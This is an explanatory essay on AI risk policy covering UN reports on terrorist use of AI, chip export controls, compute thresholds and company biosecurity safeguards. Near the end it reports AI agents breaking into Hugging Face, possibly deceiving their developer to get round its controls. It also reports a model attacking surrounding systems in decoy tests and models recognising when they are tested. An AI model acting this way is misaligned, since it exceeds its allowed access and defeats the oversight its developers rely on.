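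Defenders of such estimates reply that any decision implies some probability. A government that refuses to slow AI down is betting that the danger is small enough to accept, even if no official writes down a figure. Stating an estimate such as 50% lets critics challenge it, whereas an unstated assumption that the risk is tiny may go unnoticed.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because a decision usually implies a range of probabilities, not a single number. In the invented example, a $10 billion measure that removes a fifth of the risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe is worth buying if the catastrophe's probability is above 0.5%. An official who buys it might believe the probability is 1% or 50%. Another might believe it is 4% and still refuse, thinking that the measure would remove only a fiftieth of the risk and so break even at 5%. People can't avoid judging how likely a catastrophe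 is, but that doesn't mean an expert's figure is accurate enough to help them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal also involves such a judgement, because somebody has to decide how wide the range of estimates should be. This hardly matters for cheap measures, since a reporting rule can be worth having at 1% as well as at 50%, but it matters much more for expensive ones. A halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion and removed half the risk in the example would break even at 20%. Christiano's figure would justify the halt but a colleague's 5% would not, and the government has no available method for determining which of them is right. It would do better to ask each of them what they expect to see in the next year if they are right, and to decide in advance which of those findings would be enough for a halt.

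## The United Nations reports on terrorism and AI

In 2021 two United Nations bodies published two reports on terrorism and AI. The UN Counter-Terrorism Centre (UNCCT) helps governments prevent terrorism, and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) studies crime. *Algorithms and Terrorism*, funded by Saudi Arabia, assesses the threat, and enough time has passed to compare its forecast with events. *Countering Terrorism Online with Artificial Intelligence*, funded by Japan, is a guide for police and counter-terrorism agencies in South and South-East Asia.

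Specialists at the two bodies worked mainly from articles, official reports and news stories. For the guide, they also interviewed people at NATO, London's Metropolitan Police and elsewhere. They held a separate online meeting of outside experts for each report and based the recommendations on what those experts told them.

The threat report's recommendations are mild. UNICRI and UNCCT recommend monitoring whether terrorists adopt AI and researching attacks on AI systems, and they want governments to consider guidelines for responding to AI-enabled attacks. They also suggest exploring how AI could help counter such attacks while respecting human rights, and they warn against exaggerating the threat.

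The guide covers six uses of AI: predicting terrorist activity, spotting signs of radicalisation, detecting false information that terrorists spread, removing terrorist content, answering terrorist propaganda, and sorting large amounts of data. UNICRI and UNCCT write that AI "is not perfect and may never be". They advise agencies to assess the effects on human rights before using any such tool, and to have a trained person make every final decision.

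### Twenty-seven experts and three stories

The experts who met in February 2021 to review the threat report included people from Europol, NATO, the Russian foreign ministry, universities and security companies. UNICRI and UNCCT asked 27 of them how likely it was that somebody would use AI maliciously for terrorist purposes. Twelve (44%) answered "very likely", fifteen (56%) "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely".

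The question as published has no time limit or minimum level of harm. The "very likely" group would be right if a terrorist used software to translate a leaflet in 2040 or killed a thousand people with drones in 2022. The experts may therefore have agreed about much less than it appears from the figures.

Some members of the panel worked for Trend Micro, Malwarebytes and Link11, which sell protection against cyberattacks. UNICRI and UNCCT cite a warning by the researcher Renske van der Veer that consultants and companies may have an interest in keeping people alarmed about problems they sell services for. The warning applies to this panel too, though companies that deal with hackers every day also know things that others don't.

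The panel also rated three invented stories on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Story | What AI does in it | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists spoil a country's vaccine supply and bring down its prime minister | Identifies hospital staff on camera footage, guesses a password, unlocks encrypted files, fakes the prime minister's voice | 3.1 |
| Five drones hunt down and kill a critic of a terrorist group | Recognises his face | 2.8 |
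| Bombers slip across borders on shared passports | Blends two people's faces into one passport photograph | 3.8 |

The passport story, which got the highest rating, depends least on AI. Terrorists have long travelled on forged passports, and the bombs in the story are ordinary. The vaccine story got a higher rating than the drone story, although far more steps have to succeed. The terrorists must get into the police cameras, choose a useful employee, guess her password, decrypt the hospital's files, warm the freezers overnight and erase their traces. In 2021 no AI tool could have decrypted the files if the hospital had set up modern encryption properly.

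UNICRI and UNCCT clearly label the stories as fiction. They write in the previous chapter that their catalogue of possible uses is not meant to indicate how likely each one is. But an average rating given to one decimal place, such as 3.1, looks like a measurement, and nobody can check it against events because it does not correspond to any probability.

### From no evidence to a recommendation

UNICRI and UNCCT report that they found no clear evidence of any terrorist organisation using AI directly. They quote the UN team that monitors Islamic State and al-Qaeda, which judged that neither group had made significant progress with new technology in late 2020. They then argue that a lack of evidence does not mean a lack of interest, and that it is "prudent to assume" that terrorists are aware of AI. This assumption is reasonable, since almost everybody with a phone had heard of AI by 2021.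 But awareness is weak evidence that terrorists will use AI, because most people who have heard of a technology never use it as a weapon.

The reports give only weak evidence that terrorists were interested in using AI. In 2016 Islamic State apparently tested a car with mannequins inside, but somebody was driving it by remote control. In 2018 British prosecutors said that two of the group's supporters had planned to use a driverless car in attacks. In 2020 another supporter shared a video claiming that the authorities could use facial recognition to identify people who had covered their faces, which is better evidence that terrorists feared AI than that they planned to use it.

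Drones are a stronger precedent. Islamic State went from showing interest in them to using them successfully in less than a year, and in 2017 it claimed to have killed or wounded 39 soldiers with them in one week. UNICRI and UNCCT call drones an "AI-related technology" because some can partly fly themselves, but they concede that terrorists' drones depended heavily on human control. Islamic State took up drones because they were cheap and easy to buy. UNICRI and UNCCT say AI was neither cheap nor dependable in 2021, which is a reason to expect terrorists to adopt it more slowly than drones.

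UNICRI and UNCCT assess the threat as a combination of intention and capability, and reach no firm conclusion about either. Islamic State's hackers mostly ran other people's programs without really understanding them. But terrorists can buy tools they cannot build. In 2020 an activist reportedly paid about $200 for access to Moscow's facial recognition system and received a record of her own movements. UNICRI and UNCCT think terrorists may be better placed to trick other people's AI systems than to use AI themselves. This can take little skill. An artist in Berlin made Google Maps report a traffic jam by carrying 99 phones through the streets.

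Since the assessment is inconclusive, they advise governments to "err on the side of caution". They cite the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, which blamed a failure of imagination, and write that without evidence "only through speculation can adequate levels of preparedness be ensured". That exaggerates how much speculation preparedness requires. A separate thermometer in a hospital's vaccine freezer protects against a broken compressor as well as the terrorists in the story. Imagination is more useful for noticing weak points like the freezer than for estimating who will attack them.

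In its introduction and recommendations, the guide instead bases the case for using AI against terrorists on the amount of terrorist material already online, and hardly mentions terrorists using AI. Facebook had removed more than 26 million pieces of content from groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda in two years, and investigators could spend years searching through the data in a large case. UNICRI and UNCCT conclude that AI has "considerable potential" to help. Because this argument is based on a present problem, it would hold even if terrorists never used AI.

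It is still a weak argument for some of the six uses. Terrorist attacks are rare and cases of radicalisation are often unique, as the guide acknowledges, so there is little data to train a system to recognise them. Rarity can also mean that most alarms are false, even when a tool is accurate. Suppose 100 of a network's 10 million users are recruiting for a terrorist group, and a tool catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 99 recruiters and about 100,000 innocent people. Sorting documents that police have already seized is much safer, because a mistake there usually just wastes some of an investigator's time.

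### Martini's analysis

Alice Martini, who studies how people talk and write about terrorism, analysed both reports in the *Review of International Studies* in 2026. She uses Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's 2009 idea of a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared picture of a future society that a state's technological projects reflect and help to bring about. For example, American officials saw themselves as keeping a dangerous nuclear technology under control, while South Korean officials saw nuclear power as a way to develop the nation, so the two countries adopted different policies for similar reactors. Other scholars have since extended the idea to companies and international bodies.

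Martini labelled passages in the two reports without deciding on the categories in advance, then grouped the labels into larger narratives. She found three that support one another: that AI is spreading and nobody can stop it, that terrorists will therefore adopt it sooner or later, and that governments must adopt it too to keep up. Building on Aradau and van Munster's work on precaution, she argues that the less officials know about such a threat, the more necessary action seems.

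Martini mainly argues that speculation gained the standing of expert knowledge. UNICRI and UNCCT have technocratic authority, which rests on a claim to neutral technical expertise. When they sort imagined attacks into types and publish experts' ratings of them, the attacks begin to look like findings. She thinks this makes a political choice about surveillance look like a technical necessity.

The ratings are good evidence for this claim, as is UNICRI and UNCCT's question of whether terrorists would take up AI, "or perhaps better 'when'". Some of Martini's other readings are less convincing. UNICRI and UNCCT write that terrorists may have used AI "passively, or even unwittingly", as anyone does when talking to a phone's voice assistant. Martini takes this as a sign that even everyday use has become dangerous, but in context they are only explaining what their finding of no evidence covers.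 She also connects the passport story with the figure of a terrorist disguised as a refugee, although the story contains no refugees.

A larger problem is that her interpretation is hard to disprove. When UNICRI and UNCCT sound certain, she takes it as evidence that they are constructing a threat. When they express doubts or raise human rights, she argues that the narrative turns the doubts into technical problems. She may be right, but a sincere and careful report would contain the same caveats. Another researcher could test her reading by coding the reports independently, or by comparing them with UN reports on a threat that everybody accepts as real.

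Two reports cannot show much about the world's governments. Martini doesn't claim that the imaginary has become established practice, and she offers no evidence that any state acted on the reports. Some of the pressure to adopt such technology also predates the reports. According to the Global Center on Cooperative Security, Security Council Resolution 2396 of 2017 required states to set up systems for collecting biometric data, such as fingerprints and photographs, to identify terrorists.

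She also does not test whether the advice was prudent, which would take a different kind of study. Much of the advice required so little that it was worth following even if the threat was unlikely.

A later newspaper article illustrates her central claim better than most of the passages she quotes. *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* (Koithara, 2025) presented the threat report as new and dated it to May 2025. Its headline attributed to the UN an answer given by 12 people at an online meeting, although the report has a disclaimer that its findings do not necessarily reflect the UN's views.

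The wrong date may have come from UNICRI's website, which seems to attach a changing date to the 2021 report. One copy of the site's publications list dates the report to 21 October 2026, and another dates it to 17 January 2026. Nobody has confirmed that this misled the newspaper. The mistake matters because the report predates ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. Readers in 2025 would have thought that the experts were judging the AI systems then in use, which the experts had never seen.

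### What terrorists have done with AI

In a May 2026 review of the evidence in the journal *CTC Sentinel*, the security researchers Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin report that terrorists have used generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, to create propaganda and to translate and transcribe existing material. An English-language magazine of Islamic State's Khorasan branch has encouraged its readers to use AI tools.

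Glazzard and colleagues consider what a tool lets terrorists do, whatever its makers intended. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a small Swiss timer, sold to remind drivers when their parking would run out, was a cheap and reliable way to set off bombs. Terrorists have usually preferred simple technology like this. Chatbots are attractive by this standard because they are cheap, easy to use and available to almost anyone with an internet connection.

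Glazzard and colleagues find that generative AI helps terrorists do some work more efficiently, mainly producing propaganda and researching targets, but they find little evidence that it has given terrorists new abilities. Chemical and biological weapons still seem to require skills that a chatbot cannot easily supply, and al-Qaeda has never shown a serious ability to use them, despite years of investment. Barack Obama warned in 2009 that terrorists wanted to launch cyberattacks, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. This record is a reason to doubt the vaccine story in particular.

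They also doubt that more propaganda will produce many more terrorists. People tend to ignore or resist messages that conflict with their beliefs, and attention is scarce because everybody else is producing more material too. Religious extremists may also distrust machine-written texts. This argument is plausible for leaflets and videos, but much of the research behind it concerns one-way messages, whereas a chatbot can talk with one lonely person for weeks.

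Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth, after discussing the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. The chatbot encouraged him but probably did not give him the idea, since he had earlier applied for military and police posts that could have brought him close to the royal family. A British court convicted him of treason rather than a terrorism offence.

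Two American cases from 2025 are closer to what the UN's experts feared. On 1 January a soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas as the explosives inside it went off. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to detonate them. OpenAI said the answers contained only information already available online, along with warnings. The FBI described the case mainly as a suicide, so it is a doubtful example of terrorism.

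The other case is harder to dismiss because a chatbot appears to have been part of the preparation for a real attack. In May, Guy Bartkus died when he set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four people. The FBI called the attack terrorism. According to a court filing, he had used an AI chat program to research explosives made from ammonium nitrate and fuel. Bombers have used that mixture for decades, and prosecutors accused another man of sending him the ammonium nitrate. We don't know whether he would have carried out the bombing without the chatbot.

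### Use and danger

The experts of 2021 were right that terrorists would use AI, but this does not show that AI has made terrorism more dangerous, which is much harder to establish.

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI | Strong: propaganda, translation, and the Palm Springs bomber's chat records |
| AI saves terrorists time | Fairly strong, mostly because it saves other people time on the same tasks |
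| AI lets terrorists do what they could not do before | Weak: experiments and scenarios, with hardly any confirmed attacks |
| AI has increased the number of people terrorists kill or injure | No good measurement that separates AI from other causes |

The *Algorithms and Terrorism* forecast was also more accurate in general than in detail. The chapter on possible uses has sixteen headings, ranging from password guessing and self-driving vehicles to "genetically targeted bio-weapons". None covers asking a chatbot how to build a bomb, as Bartkus seems to have done. The experts could hardly have described ChatGPT in early 2021, but a government that had prepared only for the three stories would have been watching for the wrong threats.

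Glazzard and colleagues point to an experiment in which researchers asked AI models for material that would be useful to terrorists. The models complied almost as often when asked directly as when the researchers used tricks to get around the safeguards. This is alarming, but it also suggests that most would-be terrorists did not lack information. If they had, one might expect such easy access to have led to more attacks, and more effective ones, by now. Buying materials and keeping a plan secret are still difficult, and few people are willing to kill.

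An attacker's use of AI can also help the police. In both American cases, investigators recovered the attacker's conversations with an AI system. A company that monitors its chatbot might notice a plan in time to stop it, although that would mean watching millions of people who aren't planning attacks. A terrorist who runs an openly available model on a private computer avoids such monitoring.

The finding of limited change has its own weaknesses. Glazzard and colleagues based their argument on published studies and did not count plots. No one has empirically tested the checklists they adapted for judging a technology's appeal to terrorists. One of the studies they cite to show that terrorists' use of AI has had little impact dates from July 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Intelligence agencies also keep many foiled plots secret, so published evidence may understate what terrorists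 have tried.

Their article appeared two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2021 the best reason to doubt that terrorists would carry out serious cyberattacks was that they lacked skilled hackers. That reason is weaker now that AI agents can break into a technology company by themselves. OpenAI gives its strongest hacking model only to vetted customers, which should keep it from most terrorists for a while. How long depends largely on when somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model.

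Glazzard and colleagues are nevertheless right that preparing for AI-enabled terrorism takes time away from other threats. Officials who work on drone swarms have less time for knives and vehicles, which terrorists turned to while governments were worrying about cyberattacks. Measures that work against both old and new methods avoid most of this problem. Controls on large purchases of ammonium nitrate, for example, apply whether a bomber learnt the recipe from a chatbot or a book.

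The recommendation to monitor how terrorists adopt AI has held up best, and following it would help settle the harder claim. Investigators would have to record what each suspect asked an AI system, whether the answers were correct, and whether the suspect could easily have found them elsewhere. They would have to include failed plots as well as successful ones, because bad advice from a chatbot may have caused an attack to fail and so saved lives.

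## AI controls adopted before the harm was shown

Export controls on chips, rules based on computing power, and AI companies' own safeguards all began before anyone had shown that the harm they were meant to prevent would happen. We can ask of each what people feared, what evidence they had, who judged it, what triggered the measure, what would lift it, and what anyone has learnt since.

### Chip exports to China

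On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China used such technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) added in the rule itself that China was devoting vast resources to modernising its armed forces, partly by putting civilian technology to military use.

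According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials said at a public briefing six days later that the controls also reflected a new policy of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The military reason concerned something China was already doing, so on that basis the controls were prevention. Wanting a lead requires no evidence of harm, which makes them pre-emption, and it could justify controls indefinitely because any lead could be larger.

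The bureau asserted the military uses in its announcement without documenting them, though some evidence was already public. In 2021 the United States had blacklisted the Chinese chip designer Phytium, after reports that its processors ran a supercomputer used to help develop hypersonic missiles. That was a good reason to restrict sales to military laboratories, but the 2022 rules covered every buyer in China, including online retailers and games companies. The case for such broad rules depended on how easily these firms could pass chips or computing time to the armed forces.

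No single event prompted the rules. The bureau presented them as part of a policy review that it had described to Congress that July. The restrictions on chips took effect two weeks after the announcement, while the public had about two months to comment. The bureau did not say what finding would lead it to end the controls.

The controls have changed several times. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, designed weaker versions for China that stayed just within the limits, and the government tightened them in October 2023. In December 2025, after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, a much stronger chip. The bureau set conditions the following month. Among the conditions listed in Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could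 not exceed half of what American customers bought, and each sale still needed a licence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the change by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". His argument makes sense if the controls are meant to keep a lead. The H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips by late 2026, so China could buy it and still be behind. The argument is much weaker if the aim is to hinder Chinese weapons research, because the H200 has about three times the processing performance of the A100, one of the main chips that the 2022 rules kept out of China, and better American chips do not make it less useful to a weapons designer.

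Licensing records later raised doubts about how carefully officials had judged the danger. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May 2026 the bureau had approved the sale of 272,000 older AI chips to four Chinese companies. More than half were for Tencent, which had been on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military since January 2025. The Pentagon added the other three in June, after the approvals. In *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and came with strict conditions.

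The U.S. has approved a total of more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but its records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's family in the quarter that ended in October. In November, the company said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

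One obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricts imports of the H200 because it wants companies to buy Chinese processors. About 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Critics can argue that the controls pushed China into building its own industry. Beijing's actions fit that account, but they also fit one that supporters can give, in which China wanted its own industry anyway and would have used American chips to catch up in the meantime.

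In mid-November 2026 the bureau tightened the rules again. Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could often rent time on them in data centres abroad, and the bureau had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power this way. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. Suppliers also need licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because the government fears that buyers there will divert chips to China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

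The limit seems inconsistent with the same bureau's approval of 150,000 chips for Tencent a few months earlier, but different officials were in charge. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split within the government. The rule's stated purpose was to stop companies from evading existing restrictions, so it depends on whatever evidence supports those restrictions.

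We can't tell how much harm the controls have prevented, because we can't observe what China would have done with free access to the chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best on several tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on one of the weaker chips Nvidia made for China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said the year before that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. So the controls hampered DeepSeek but did not stop it. This is evidence about the size of America's lead, but we learn very little from it about Chinese weapons, which the bureau had put first among its reasons for the controls.

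### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Governments that want to regulate only the most dangerous models need a way to pick them out, preferably before anyone has trained them. Several have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words and parts of words), so training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

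Using compute as a measure of danger assumes that more compute makes a model more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. There was good evidence for the first assumption. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, and the trend held over a very wide range. But nobody had found a comparable law for danger, and a slight improvement in predicting text does not show whether a model has learnt a dangerous skill, such as how to break into a bank.

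President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. No publicly known model had passed that threshold when Biden signed the order. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, because a fairly small model of this kind might help somebody design a pathogen.

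President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, without citing any finding that large models were safe. The measure was intended to produce evidence, but the companies' reports were confidential, so the public never found out whether officials had learnt anything useful from them.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. But the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it seems just as capable, and can change the threshold.

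These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and take the model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

American states have partly replaced Biden's order. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Starting in 2027, California's technology department must advise every year on whether the definitions in SB 53 are out of date, which gives legislators a yearly opportunity to change the computing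 threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a law, SB 315.

### Does compute pick out the right models?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in a 2024 essay on compute thresholds that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. DeepSeek's R1, for example, competed with some of the best models in the world, although training its underlying model took only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above, counting only the parameters that are active at any one time. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

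A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful each year as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that has continued, a developer could now match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 using about 4.4 × 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to its training compute.

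In a 2024 paper, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend the use of compute thresholds in regulation. They accept that compute is a crude measure of risk and recommend it only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is not yet a model to test for dangerous abilities. Compute is also fairly easy to check, and a high threshold exempts almost all small companies and university researchers.

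This defence works well for a duty to report or run tests, since a developer whose harmless model exceeds the threshold loses only some staff time. It would not work for a ban on training above the threshold, because a ban would treat the crude measure as proof of danger. It also does not help with dangerous models below the threshold, which regulators will miss unless they can also designate models on other grounds, as the European Commission can.

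A fixed threshold also produces more false alarms and more missed harms over time. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, many of which no longer seemed remarkable, while developers could build increasingly capable models below that level. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but increase the missed harms. Regulators would do better to revise what they measure as well as the threshold.

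The break-ins of 2026 suggest that using compute to decide which companies to regulate covers the right ones, at least for now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built the models involved, and these laws are aimed at developers of that size. California's definition of an incident may be a bigger weakness. It covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The break-in could still count if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that indicated a greater risk of catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could dispute that well past the 15-day reporting deadline.

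### Safeguards against biological weapons

AI companies began restricting their own models before most of these laws took effect. Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its policy required Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having determined whether the model could provide such help.

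Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, after releasing an earlier model, the company decided to apply stronger safeguards to its next leading model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to start learning from its mistakes. Test results for the new model, Opus 4, also contributed to the activation. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier model on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested before.

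The main safeguard against misuse is a set of separate AI models that read users' requests and Opus 4's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic expected them to block some harmless requests and set up a way for vetted organisations to get exemptions. It said the checks moderately increased the computing needed to run the model.

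In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code. OpenAI said in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. Its tests could have underestimated the model, because testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, or overestimated it, because a model that browses the web may find the answers there.

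Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, agreed, and its *Risky Business* recommends the decision as an example for other developers. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the release, complains that OpenAI's security standard is vague and that outsiders could not check a claim to have met it. These assessments are compatible, since a company can be right to take a precaution even if the public cannot tell how well it has done so. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5 the following month, so a judgement first made about one unusual product was becoming routine.

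### A trial with 153 novices

The companies feared that AI would help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading language models and the other 76 to use only the internet.

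The participants worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so the models could answer more freely than they would for the public.

Only four people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce. People with language models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through most of the procedures. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

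The trial bears directly on Anthropic's decision because Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use. They could also use GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Language models do not seem to have removed the main obstacles that people like these face when trying to make a virus alone. Subject experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with language models and 12% of those without would finish. They overestimated both completion rates and the gap between them.

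So few people finished, however, that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. By the formula given earlier for a search that finds nothing, someone who had thought such a doubling 50% likely should lower that estimate only to about 39% after learning that the trial found no significant difference. They also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would be a hindrance, to 2.6 times.

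The trial is also a poor guide to later models. Companies had released stronger ones by the time the results came out, and people are getting better at using them. The trial did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, and it did not include trained biologists, who may gain more from a model because they can tell when it is wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, was one of the funders, though Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

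The 2025 safeguards may therefore have been unnecessary against complete novices, though they imposed a fairly small burden. The trial does not show that adopting them was a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide nine months before the results were available.

### What "cannot rule out" does to the burden of proof

A company usually restricts a product once somebody has shown that it is dangerous. A company that acts because it "cannot rule out" a danger instead restricts the product until somebody has shown that it is safe enough. The difference matters most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a company considers a danger shown if its probability is above 90% and ruled out if it is below 5%. The company would restrict a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous under the second approach but not the first.

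In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, where government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to demonstrate that they stay within it. The American nuclear regulator, for example, wants the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core to be below one in 10,000 a year. The United States has about 94 reactors, so this standard would allow roughly one such accident a century.

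Nuclear operators must meet a numerical standard, and someone else checks whether they have met it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each accepted the burden of proof, but their announcements do not state how small the chance of a danger must be before the company considers it ruled out. Each company also judges its own evidence.

Without a numerical threshold, the burden of proof may be impossible to meet, and a provisional measure then becomes permanent. Anthropic had said that it might return Opus 4 to weaker safeguards if further study cleared the model. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Longer studies such as the laboratory trial finish after more powerful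 models have appeared, so the evidence that could justify weaker safeguards always concerns an older model. As in the two pauses in biology, a temporary measure works best when somebody can answer the safety question while the measure is in force.

Anthropic also found that its uncertainty made a weak case for action by other companies and governments, as one would expect. Being unable to rule out a risk is a good reason for a company to pay for some filters, but a wider restriction burdens competitors and governments, who can reasonably ask for stronger evidence.

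A company that adopts controls as a precaution, without declaring that its model has crossed a threshold, may avoid other duties it promised to take on at that threshold. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its next level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticises the company for changing this commitment. A reader asked in reply whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since it had only treated Opus 4 as if the model had reached ASL-3.

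### Astra and the August pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability, a question that further tests could settle. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September because of this result and experts' assessments.

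OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after it was designated Critical. The company's rules require stronger safeguards for a Critical model but do not require a halt. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI had restricted Astra because it could not rule out a danger. It released the model because it believed its safeguards reduced the danger enough, which is an easier standard to meet than ruling the danger out. Some of its evidence came from decoys set up to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The improvement is encouraging, but models increasingly recognise when they are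 being tested, so good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence than it looks.

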